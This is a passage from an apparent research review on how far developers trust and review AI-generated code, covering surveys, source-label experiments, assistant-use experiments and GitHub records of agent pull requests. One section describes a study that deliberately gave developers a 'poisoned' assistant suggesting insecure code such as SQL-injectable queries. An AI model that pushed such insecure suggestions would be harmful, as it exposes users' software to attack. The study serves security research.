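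This is reliance without much trust, which Lee and See's framework allows for when time is short or the alternative takes too much effort. Many respondents were also uneasy, and 46% worried that they would be held responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer saw as their own.

The finding seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' result that 44% of reviewers would block an AI pull request when in doubt, but the two groups were in different positions. Blocking someone else's pull request takes the reviewer little effort and sends the work back to the submitter. A developer who rejects their own agent's change has to redo the work or explain the problem to the agent. The same person might well be strict when reviewing others' pull requests and lenient with their own agent's changes.

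### How far to believe the answers

Most developers know they are supposed to review code carefully, so they have a reason to overstate how much they do. This social desirability bias makes a reviewer's claim that they would block a doubtful AI change less credible than a developer's admission that they approve code they don't understand. Some developers may not admit this even anonymously, so the true share who do it may well be higher than half.

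The design of Rahman and colleagues' survey could also have enlarged the difference between human and AI code. The two versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human one first, and the introduction said that the study compared them. Respondents could therefore guess that the researchers expected a difference. Even so, about a third trusted AI code as much as human code or more, and half kept the same standard for approval. But Rahman and colleagues note that experiments that changed only the stated author found a small penalty for AI code or none.

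The developers who answer these surveys are not typical. Stack Overflow (2025) recruited mainly through its own website, emails and social media, and 76% of respondents had used the site for at least six years. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the results, notes that respondents chose to take part and are not a random sample. The sample is poorly suited to comparing AI with forums, because developers who have given up the forum for AI are among the least likely to see the invitation. Wu and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they surveyed only current users of agents. Rahman and colleagues found many of their respondents through well-established open-source projects, where reviewing strangers' code is normal.

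Paid online surveys can attract rushed answers and, more recently, answers pasted from chatbots. Wu and colleagues offered six dollars for a valid response and received 583 submissions, of which they kept 203. They rejected 251 for being completed too quickly. One discarded answer began, "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that the respondent had pasted it from a chatbot.

Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its archive of answers to AI companies. In the 2025 press release, its chief executive followed the finding on distrust by arguing for "a trusted human intelligence layer". In 2026 the company announced that 93% of respondents wanted AI answers to cite their sources, which also suits a business that sells source material. That figure includes 52% who called citations very important and 14% who called them only "somewhat important".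 Readers can check such claims against the published tables, so the company's commercial interest is more a reason to distrust its headlines than its data.

Developers who say whether they trust AI output may not be thinking of code, since output also includes explanations, search results and documentation. Among people who did at least one task mostly with AI in 2025, 54% used it that way to search for answers and 17% to write code. Stated trust also varied by country. In India 56% of respondents trusted AI's accuracy, compared with 22% in Germany, though developers in both countries can use much the same models. The gap may partly reflect differences in their work, general attitudes to AI or habits in answering surveys. Experience mattered much less, with 47% of developers with ten or more years of work distrusting AI, compared with 43% of those in their first five.

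A developer can also distrust AI in general and reasonably trust a particular change. Suppose a developer knows that 60% of an agent's proposed changes are sound. Out of 100 changes, all 60 sound ones pass the project's tests, and so do 10 of the 40 faulty ones. If the developer looks only at changes that pass, 60 out of 70, or 86%, will be sound. The developer could therefore tell a survey that they somewhat distrust AI and still expect most of the changes they approve to be good. The ten faulty changes that pass are dangerous because the tests do not cover their faults.

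### AI and forums side by side

None of the trust questions in these surveys compares AI code with forum code. The nearest figures are about where people look for help. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% said they searched online and 70% said they asked AI. Neither figure measures trust, and the 83% does not measure forum use either, because an online search may lead to a forum, official documentation or an AI summary.

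Some developers turn to Stack Overflow to check AI answers or resolve problems with them. In 2025, 35% of respondents visited the site after problems with an AI answer. In 2026, 16% said they were visiting more often to check the sources of AI answers, although 64% were visiting less for simple questions. This suggests that some may consider the forum more authoritative, but a second opinion is useful even from an equally fallible source. The surveys also do not report how many developers ask an AI to check a forum answer.

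In 2025, 46% of surveyed developers said they distrusted AI's accuracy, but this does not establish that developers trust forum code more. A developer may have a low opinion of both sources and still trust the agent more. Acar and colleagues' experiment showed that people may paste forum code without much faith in it. To compare trust in the two, a survey would need to show developers a forum snippet and an agent's change for the same task and ask how likely each is to work and to be secure.

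## Experiments that change only the label on the code

Developers who say in a survey that they distrust AI code may distrust AI as a source, or they may have seen faults in the code it writes. Researchers can isolate the first reason with a source label, a notice saying who or what wrote the code. They show all reviewers the same code, tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare the results. If the researchers assign the labels at random, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from what the reviewers believe about the source.

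A lower approval rate under one label does not necessarily mean better reviewing, because reviewers may be rejecting more sound code as well as more faulty code. Suppose 60% of reviewers approve the unsafe balance lookup when they think a person wrote it, and 50% when they think an AI did. If approval of a safe lookup also falls, from 90% to 80%, the AI label has only made reviewers stricter, not more careful. To distinguish the two effects, an experiment needs both sound code and code with a seeded fault, a known error that researchers added.

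It also matters whether each person sees one label or both. Someone who sees both, as participants did in Rahman and colleagues' survey, can guess the purpose of the study.

### Effects on the decision

The largest of these experiments avoids both problems. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review code changes that included a proposed revision, of the kind a reviewer can accept with one click on sites such as GitHub. Each participant saw either simple or complex code, with a label attributing the revision to a human or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others were not, so the researchers could count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

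The label had no statistically supported effect on these outcomes, but complexity did. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported difference in the effect of complexity between the two labels.

This is good evidence against a large label effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift in acceptance of three or four percentage points, which would matter to a company that reviews thousands of changes. If 385 people split evenly between two labels and about half accept the revision, a rough 95% interval for the difference extends 10 points either side of the estimate. The interval would be wider for the incorrect revisions alone.

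In an earlier experiment, reported in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues gave 37 students pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted slightly fewer of those labelled as a machine's work. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool from before today's language models, so the result may be weak evidence of how reviewers see current agents.

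Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found a clearer preference for human work by giving people a chance to change their minds. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed the answers of 93 who agreed to the use of their data and passed enough attention checks. Participants examined four real security flaws in Java projects, one of which let a specially made ZIP archive write files outside the folder it was meant to unpack into. For each flaw, they chose the better of two patches.

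After participants had made their first choice, the researchers told them that a human had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. All the patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that they could fix the flaws.

| What participants heard about the patch they had chosen | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
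|---|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| An AI wrote it | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

The counts refer to decisions, and each participant made four. The 44 switches came from 38 different people, so a few participants with strong views cannot explain the result. Participants still kept the patch labeled as AI-written 83% of the time. The difference between the two labels was about one decision in nine.

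The professionals showed no difference, but 28 decisions under each label are too few to tell whether experience protects people from the effect. A rough 95% interval for the professionals' difference extends 13 or 14 points either way, which includes an effect as large as the students'.

Participants did not mention the source in 73% of the written explanations for their final choice. Some of them still switched, perhaps because a second look had changed their minds. Other participants said they trusted humans more. In three explanations, participants said the code showed who had written it, although no human had written any of it.

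The design probably exaggerates how much the preference would matter in ordinary work. Participants had to choose between two patches that both worked, so even a slight preference for human authors could determine their choice. The source was also the only new information they received before choosing again, which drew attention to it. A developer reviewing an agent's change usually has no human-written alternative to compare it with, and a mild preference for human work may not lead them to reject the change.

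### Effects on reading

Labels seem to affect how people read code more than whether they accept it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The code came from two popular open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it. The researchers shortened the files, added faults, and then labelled some segments of 2 to 25 lines as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI.

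Each segment carried the label for only some participants. The instructions described a company that allowed AI-generated code only if developers labelled it, so participants had reason to assume that a person had written any unlabelled segments.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On one six-line segment, which otherwise took about 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds, or 33%. On a 25-line segment it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. This was the largest effect among seven segments, and the estimates for single segments are imprecise because people read at very different speeds. For very short code there was no meaningful difference.

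Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, and the researchers concluded that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

That conclusion may be too strong, because someone who reads a passage twice may check it better than someone who reads it once, while making jumps of the same length. The most direct test would be whether participants found more of the added faults in labelled code, but the researchers did not score this and told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

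The extra time is not a reliable measure of suspicion either. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some treated it as a specification and looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. A reviewer who had no doubts about AI might do the same. The label also came with a timestamp and highlighting, which could attract attention regardless of its wording.

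Of the 32 participants, 12 changed what they looked for when they saw the label, and 20 said they applied the same criteria to all the code. Participants who trusted AI less tended to concentrate on the logic of its code. One test manager said they trusted AI code more than human code, because they expected people to make more logical errors and AI to produce more quality problems, such as poor style. Yet this manager spent longer on the two files with labelled code than on the two without.

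Believing that an AI wrote the code can also make a reviewer less willing to assume that an oddity has a purpose. One game developer told the researchers that if a person had written strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", but that the same complexity in an AI's function simply looked strange.

*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) used eye tracking to study how reviewers read patches presented as the work of a person or an automated tool. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a patch was automated. Focusing on the tests is sensible if they would expose a fault, but the agent's tests of the balance lookup would not.

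There is some evidence that knowing the source of code can help. Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 28 students code written by an AI and told only some of them where it came from. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the informed students put more effort into some kinds of checking and were better at repairing the code. Their mental workload also rose, according to the guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which notes that the experiment used only short pieces of code.

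The students had to repair the code, so the extra checking had an obvious use. A reviewer with a queue of pull requests may not make the same effort. Singh and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to that situation, found no reliable improvement in decisions from the label. People may read AI-labelled code for longer and still accept the same mistakes, particularly when the code is complex.

### Other sources of trust

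None of these experiments suggests that people trust code more when it is labeled "AI-written" than when it is attributed to a human developer. The label seems to have little effect on decisions, and any effect tends to count against the AI. If developers do accept an agent's code too readily, the cause is probably something that label experiments hold constant or leave out.

Real agents do not write the same code as people, so the code itself could affect how many mistakes reviewers accept. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, reviewers wrongly accepted more revisions when the code was more complex, whichever label it carried. An agent that writes longer and more complicated changes could therefore get more mistakes past its reviewers without anyone trusting it more.

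Neat presentation could have a similar effect. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to rate three designs for an application programming interface (API), which sets out the requests that one program accepts from others. Human engineers wrote two of the designs, and a version of GPT-4o trained on Google's design rules wrote the third. The experts, who weren't told which was which, gave the AI's design higher average scores than both human designs on 10 of 11 measures. Only three experts correctly identified the AI's design afterwards, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing.

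Several of those who mistook the design for human work pointed to its consistency and its coverage of unusual cases. One said that "the attention to detail felt very deliberate". Consistent detail in a person's work often shows that they have thought about the problem, but an AI trained on style rules can produce it without such thought. The design, for a children's social network, gave parents no way to block particular kinds of content.

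The high ratings may have been deserved, however. The AI's design also scored highest for meeting the requirements, and the human designs may have had worse omissions. The experiment involved one task and a model trained for it, so it shows that unlabeled AI work can earn good ratings, but not that polish makes people overrate it. The matching names and passing tests in an agent's change to the balance lookup might also raise its ratings. A label experiment would not detect this effect because both groups see equally tidy code.

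In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed patches marked as high or low priority and attributed to senior or junior authors. The students rated high-priority patches as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality, but were no more likely to accept them. The author's seniority changed where the students looked but not how well they performed. Part of the paper's methods section describes a different experiment, so the details need caution. The results still fit the broader pattern that information about a patch can affect how people read and rate it without changing their decision.

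### What the experiments leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the code. Participants had not asked for the change or watched an agent build it, and they did not need the feature, so they could usually reject the code without losing anything, unlike a developer rejecting their own agent's work.

Participants also did not work with an agent that summarised its changes and answered questions. A clear explanation, even a wrong one, could reassure a developer more than the word "AI" worries them. Khojah and colleagues' participants saw a prompt, but it contained a request for code, not an argument that the code was correct.

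Developers also build up experience with a particular tool. Khojah and colleagues invented CodeForgeAI to keep such experience from affecting the results. Iannone and colleagues said only that an AI had written the patch, and they suggest repeating the experiment with the names of well-known models. Someone who has approved 200 changes from the same agent, with few visible problems, may respond very differently to that agent's name than to "AI" in general. An experiment that lasts about an hour can't show how that trust develops.

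None of these experiments labelled code as copied from a forum, which is their most important omission for comparing agents with forums. *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort* comes closer than most. The researchers altered the apparent reputation of a Java file's source, along with the file's readability and organisation, and asked programmers how trustworthy and reusable the code was. But a source with a poor reputation is not the same as a forum, where a stranger's answer may have hundreds of votes.

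An experiment that labels code only as human-written or AI-written cannot show whether reviewers trust agent code more than forum code. Suppose reviewers approve the same code 70% of the time when they think a colleague wrote it, 65% when they think an agent did, and 50% when they think someone copied it from a forum. An experiment with only the first two labels would find a 5-point penalty for agent code, even though reviewers favour it over forum code by 15 points. If they instead approved the forum version 68% of the time, the experiment would find the same penalty, but reviewers would favour forum code by 3 points.

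## Experiments in which people program with an AI assistant

Other experiments are closer to everyday work, because most participants asked an AI assistant for code, checked whether it ran and decided whether it was good enough. Most of the researchers also compared participants' confidence with the quality of their work. The assistants were chatbots and completion tools, and the early ones used models that are now several generations old.

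### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers to the same questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison with a forum. They gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked each reply against the accepted forum answer and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies, most often because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When its code was wrong, the fault was usually in the logic or the use of a library function, and rarely a syntax error, which a computer would have rejected at once.

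The study has no comparable figure for the forum, because the researchers used its accepted answers as part of their standard of correctness. The 52% shows that ChatGPT was often wrong in 2023, but not how much more reliable the forum was.

The researchers then asked 12 people, mostly students, to compare the two answers to each of up to eight questions. Participants preferred the forum's answer to ChatGPT's about 65% of the time. They also rated the forum's answers as more correct, at an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's. Nobody told them which answer was which, but they guessed correctly 81% of the time.

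Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so someone who picked among its answers at random would have chosen a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT in only about 20 comparisons, so the difference between 77% and 63% could easily be chance and is weak evidence that the wrong answers were especially persuasive.

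Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They could run the code and search the web, but they had only 20 minutes for about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer. They often missed errors they could find only by running the code or reading long documentation. Afterwards, seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors.

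The 39% alone does not show that people trust AI answers too much, because Kabir and colleagues did not report how often participants missed errors in the forum answers. The same people might have missed a stranger's mistakes just as often. The researchers also barred participants from opening the Stack Overflow page, where a comment or a competing answer might have exposed an error.

### Less secure code and more confidence

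The best-known evidence that assistants make people overconfident comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could use the web.

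| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to an SQL database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The percentages include people who did not finish a task, and those in the last row are sums of the published categories.

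People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the groups were so small that each person without the assistant accounted for 7 percentage points of that group's results. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). When they ran the same analysis on each task separately, no difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The abstract's statement that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" is based on simpler tests of particular tasks.

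The database task involves the same fault as the balance lookup. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it, a barely statistically significant difference. But in the paper's results table the second figure is 21%, which fits the other percentages for that task better. If 21% is correct, chance could easily explain the difference. The assistant often built the query by joining pieces of text, as in the unsafe lookup, so it could certainly introduce the fault, but it is much less clear that people who had only the web avoided it more often.

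On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure. For example, among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Among these experiments' results, this comes closest to showing that people are more confident in AI-assisted code than in code they wrote with the help of the web.

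Within the assistant group, people with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. On the file task, they rated their trust in its security at 4.0 on average, while people with secure answers rated it at 1.5. On the signing task, the averages were 3.5 and 1.0. But the lower averages come from only four people on the file task and one on the signing task, because so few in this group gave secure answers.

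Trust may have led some participants to check less. One said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". But checking may also have affected trust, since participants rated their trust after they had finished. Those who had found and repaired a fault in the assistant's code had a reason to trust it less. Consistent with this, 87% of the secure answers differed considerably from anything the assistant had suggested.

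### Why another experiment found a smaller cost

A year earlier, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had found that using an AI assistant made code only slightly less secure, if at all. Fifty-eight students wrote functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an assistant that also used a Codex model and suggested short pieces of code as they typed. The students had two weeks and could use the web, including Stack Overflow.

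The researchers tested whether students with the assistant made severe security errors at a rate more than 10% higher than that of students without it. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), although students with the assistant made fewer severe errors per line.

The assisted group produced more errors in total because it finished more work. Its functions that passed the tests contained 278 severe errors, compared with 180 in the unassisted group, but the error rate per function was nearly the same.

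Students in the assisted group typed about 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the errors, so the assistant was not the main source of the faults. But its suggestions did spread particular mistakes. One common error, using memory that the program might already have released, appeared in the work of 24 assisted students, and in 17 of those cases it first appeared in a suggestion.

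The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing a particular fact, such as which encryption method is safe, and a search might turn up that fact when the assistant did not. In the other experiment, students had to manage memory in C, which requires constant care, and both groups made more than two severe errors per working function. The programming language matters too, because Perry and colleagues' C task was the one exception in their results. In that task, though, the assistant often replied in the wrong language, and some participants made it easier by leaving out the commas.

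The tools also encouraged different ways of working. Students who received a line or two at a time still had to build the function, while Perry and colleagues' participants could ask for a complete answer and paste it in. Approving an agent's work is more like pasting in a complete answer. Sandoval and colleagues used their final questionnaire to ask about students' backgrounds, so their experiment provides no evidence about confidence.

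### When the assistant suggests insecure code

An ordinary assistant gives some people good code and others bad code, which makes it hard to measure how well they catch faults. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by giving 20 of its 30 professional developers an assistant that suggested insecure code. Ten could ask it for whole snippets, and ten had a version that completed what they were typing. The other ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the participants that the experiment was about security.

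| Fault in the finished code | Whole snippets | Completions | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Letting outsiders run commands on the computer | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Developers who asked for whole snippets usually skimmed the code, checked that it gave the expected output and submitted it. Four said they were not confident that they understood it. Expertise in security helped only some of them. Of the four security specialists among the ten developers, two accepted the insecure suggestion in every task. One of the few developers who rejected suggestions did so because he doubted that the tool was reliable, and said he would otherwise have used its code.

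Developers with the completion tool usually began by searching the web. Many pasted or retyped code they found there, and so ignored or never saw the tool's suggestions. For most of the faults, the completion-tool group did better than the developers who asked for whole snippets. This shows that finding a solution elsewhere can protect a developer from a bad assistant, but not that web code is safer than ordinary AI code, because the researchers had made the AI code insecure. One participant who wrote her own code for the last task said that if she started with the tool, she would come to see its suggestion as the only way to do the job.

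SQL injection is the exception. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote a vulnerable query, so the assistant could hardly have made the results worse. A reviewer who misses this fault in an agent's change may not know how to recognise it in any code, and trusting the agent less would not teach them to.

Oh and colleagues had also surveyed 238 people, mostly students, about the two types of tool. About 51% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, but only 12% said the same of tools that generate whole snippets. In the laboratory study, developers who asked for snippets accepted more insecure code. This is another case in which low stated trust did not prevent high reliance, although the survey and the laboratory study involved different people, and participants could have meant very different things by "trust".

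### Experiments with newer models

Two experiments published in 2026 used newer models, though neither tested a current coding agent. Unlike earlier research, neither found both less secure code and clearly greater confidence.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 freelancers to write a small web application with user accounts. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and a third used no AI. All could consult the web and were told to pay attention to security. The researchers then checked each working program for five kinds of weakness.

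| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Programs open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Programs that stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Participants' own security rating, out of 7 | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |

The AI groups' programs were more secure overall, but the differences were not statistically significant. People who used Gemini also rated their work as slightly more secure, which may have been justified. The larger problem was that, on average, participants in all three groups thought their programs were fairly secure, although the programs failed more than half of the checks.

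The results may somewhat overstate how well Gemini users performed. Jost and colleagues excluded people in the Gemini groups who had not used Gemini or had used another AI tool, and some of these people may have given up on Gemini because it was giving poor answers.

In the other experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers attempted one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 91% of developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 45% without it.

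Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task. By the researchers' count, participants recognised this in 8 of the 44 solutions they wrote without Copilot and 3 of the 44 they wrote with it. The difference is in the direction the earlier work would predict, but it was not statistically significant. It may also partly reflect how many people finished, since someone whose program does not run has little reason to call it secure.

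Mousavi and colleagues used a strict standard, counting a connection as insecure if the developer had not specified a recent version of the encryption protocol, even though the program might have chosen a safe one by default. Some participants who called their work secure may have had a lower standard in mind. But no participant checked that the server's certificate carried the right name, which is a serious omission by any standard.

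Developers could have obtained more secure code by asking for it. Although the researchers had said they would assess security, only two participants clearly raised it with Copilot unprompted. Copilot at first gave one of them code that accepted any certificate, the same fault as in the widespread Android snippet, but corrected it when he asked for a security check. The researchers later added a similar request to 38 of the recorded sessions. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and 42% of the missing name checks, but did not fix several faults in the Gmail code.

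### Web access as a stand-in for copying

In most of these experiments, the people without AI could use the web, which makes them only a rough approximation of a group that copies code from forums. They could also follow official documentation or write from memory, and the people with AI could search the web too. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, 84 of the 159 participants reported using Stack Overflow and 90 reported using official documentation.

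The mixture matters because Acar and colleagues found that working code was secure much more often among people who used the documentation than among those who used the forum. A web group that relied mainly on documentation could therefore write more secure code than an AI group, even if the AI's code were more secure than the forum's. The confidence ratings have the same limitation, since participants rated a finished program and may have trusted their own additions more than the code they copied.

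### Old models and lasting habits

The error rates in the early experiments come from the models of the time, and today's agents should misunderstand far fewer questions than GPT-3.5 did. Results were already more favourable in the Gemini experiment, but its tasks and participants differed too much from those in the earlier ones for a comparison to measure the improvement.

The tendency to judge code by whether it works seems to come more from people than from the assistant. It appeared among people using a deliberately insecure assistant and, less directly, among Copilot users, who rarely asked about security. People working without AI also overrated the security of their work. Instructions may matter a great deal. Among participants without AI, 90% in Oh and colleagues' study wrote a query open to SQL injection, compared with 21% in Jost and colleagues' study, who had been told to attend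 to security. The two groups differed in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

Whether a given level of confidence is too high still depends on the model. Participants missed 39% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers, but that rate may not carry over to other models either. A better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

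Newer tools may also change when developers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports interviews with 15 professional engineers and observations of them programming with AI assistants. It concludes that security thinking moves from writing the code to reviewing it, and that experience did not reliably predict who would do well. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly found that people who used AI concentrated more on evaluating and verifying results, though the comparison group had rarely or never programmed with AI before. For example, developers who write a database query themselves have to decide how to insert the customer's name, and may think of a hostile input while doing so. If an agent writes the query, they have to notice that decision during review.

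## Records of what developers accept from agents

Records from real projects avoid two problems with experiments, where participants know that researchers will look at their work and rarely have to use or maintain the code afterwards. Many projects on GitHub are public, so anyone can see what an agent proposed, how reviewers responded and whether maintainers merged the change.

Several studies draw on AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the subset, and Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the rest.

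### More approvals and fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used this collection to find out whether reviewers become more approving as they see more agent code. They studied the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Reviewers approved the change in 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

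A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, ask for changes or only comment. Most of these reviews were only comments, so the low rates do not mean that reviewers rejected everything else. Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into tenths by how many agent reviews the reviewer had already done.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
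| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The third row is the remainder after the first two. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The tenths give more weight to people who reviewed a lot, so the smaller rise between the two halves, which is 6.1 points when every reviewer counts equally, better reflects the typical reviewer.

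Yu and colleagues then collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers' approval rate was 30.7% for agent work and 37.8% for human work. By June, it had risen to about 39% for agent work and fallen to 29.1% for human work, so about half of the reversal came from the decline in approval of human work.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked the collection's 6,618 supposedly human pull requests and removed 1,044 that bots or agents had written. Yu and colleagues used all 6,618, which probably makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they were.

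### Learning, workload or habituation

Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more approval. Alternatively, they may have had too much to review, or they may have become habituated, paying less attention to something they had seen repeatedly. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation.

There is some evidence that approval did not rise only because the agents improved. When the effects of experience and calendar date were estimated separately for 343 of the reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for only 46%. But the two effects are hard to tell apart, because each reviewer's experience increases with the date and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

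The code may also improve as reviewers gain experience. Copilot's reviewers were the largest group and the only one with a clear rise of its own. With Copilot, a maintainer assigns an issue to the agent, which then writes the change. A maintainer who has done this a few times may learn which issues Copilot handles well and how to describe them. The changes they review would then get better even if Copilot stayed the same, and they would be right to approve more of them. The typical change did not get smaller over the period, but the tasks could still have become easier, since easier tasks do not always need fewer lines.

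There is little evidence on workload. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. This interval includes waiting, so the increase is consistent with a growing backlog, but it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Slower reviews were not reliably more likely to end in approval.

The main evidence for habituation is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most were generally those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would have approved more of it but inspected it as closely as before.

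Part of that connection is built into the measures, because a reviewer who approves a change often has nothing to add. If approving reviews contained no inline comments and every other review contained 1.4, the shift towards approval alone would lower the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, even if people read just as closely. The observed average was 0.79. Some approvals do include comments, so the shift's true effect is smaller, but the drop in comments is still much weaker as separate evidence than it first appears.

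Fewer comments could also follow from better code. Suppose that agent changes contain 1.25 problems each on average, and reviewers comment on 80% of them. That makes 1 comment per change, and 0.25 problems get through. Comments can then fall to 0.8 in two ways:

- The code improves to 1 problem per change, and reviewers still catch 80%. Only 0.2 problems now get through.
- The code stays the same, but reviewers catch only 64%. Now 0.45 problems get through.

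The record of comments is identical in both cases, although the number of missed problems falls by a fifth in one and nearly doubles in the other. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved. Their study therefore shows that reviewers changed, without establishing that they became careless.

### How often merged code needed fixing

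Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) come closest to measuring quality in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They searched AIDev projects with at least 500 stars for pull requests that repaired something an earlier one had broken. People checked a sample of these, and an AI judge checked the rest. The judge agreed with the human checkers about as well as they agreed with each other.

Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of merged human ones. In projects that had both, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

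This is evidence against the idea that reviewers came to favour agent work because it was better than human work. The rise in approval may still have been warranted, because the comparison covers the whole period rather than each month, and the agents' code could have been improving from a lower starting point. The fixes also include only faults that somebody noticed and repaired. The same agent opened 70% of the fixes to agent work, and a team that can hand repairs to an agent may fix smaller faults than it otherwise would. A hole like the one in the balance lookup could easily go unnoticed for more than 30 days.

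Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also give a reason not to treat the number of comments as a measure of careful review. Within the same project, an agent pull request with ten times as much review activity as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. The discussion is unlikely to have caused the faults, since difficult changes probably lead to both more discussion and more faults.

### A second study of the same reviews

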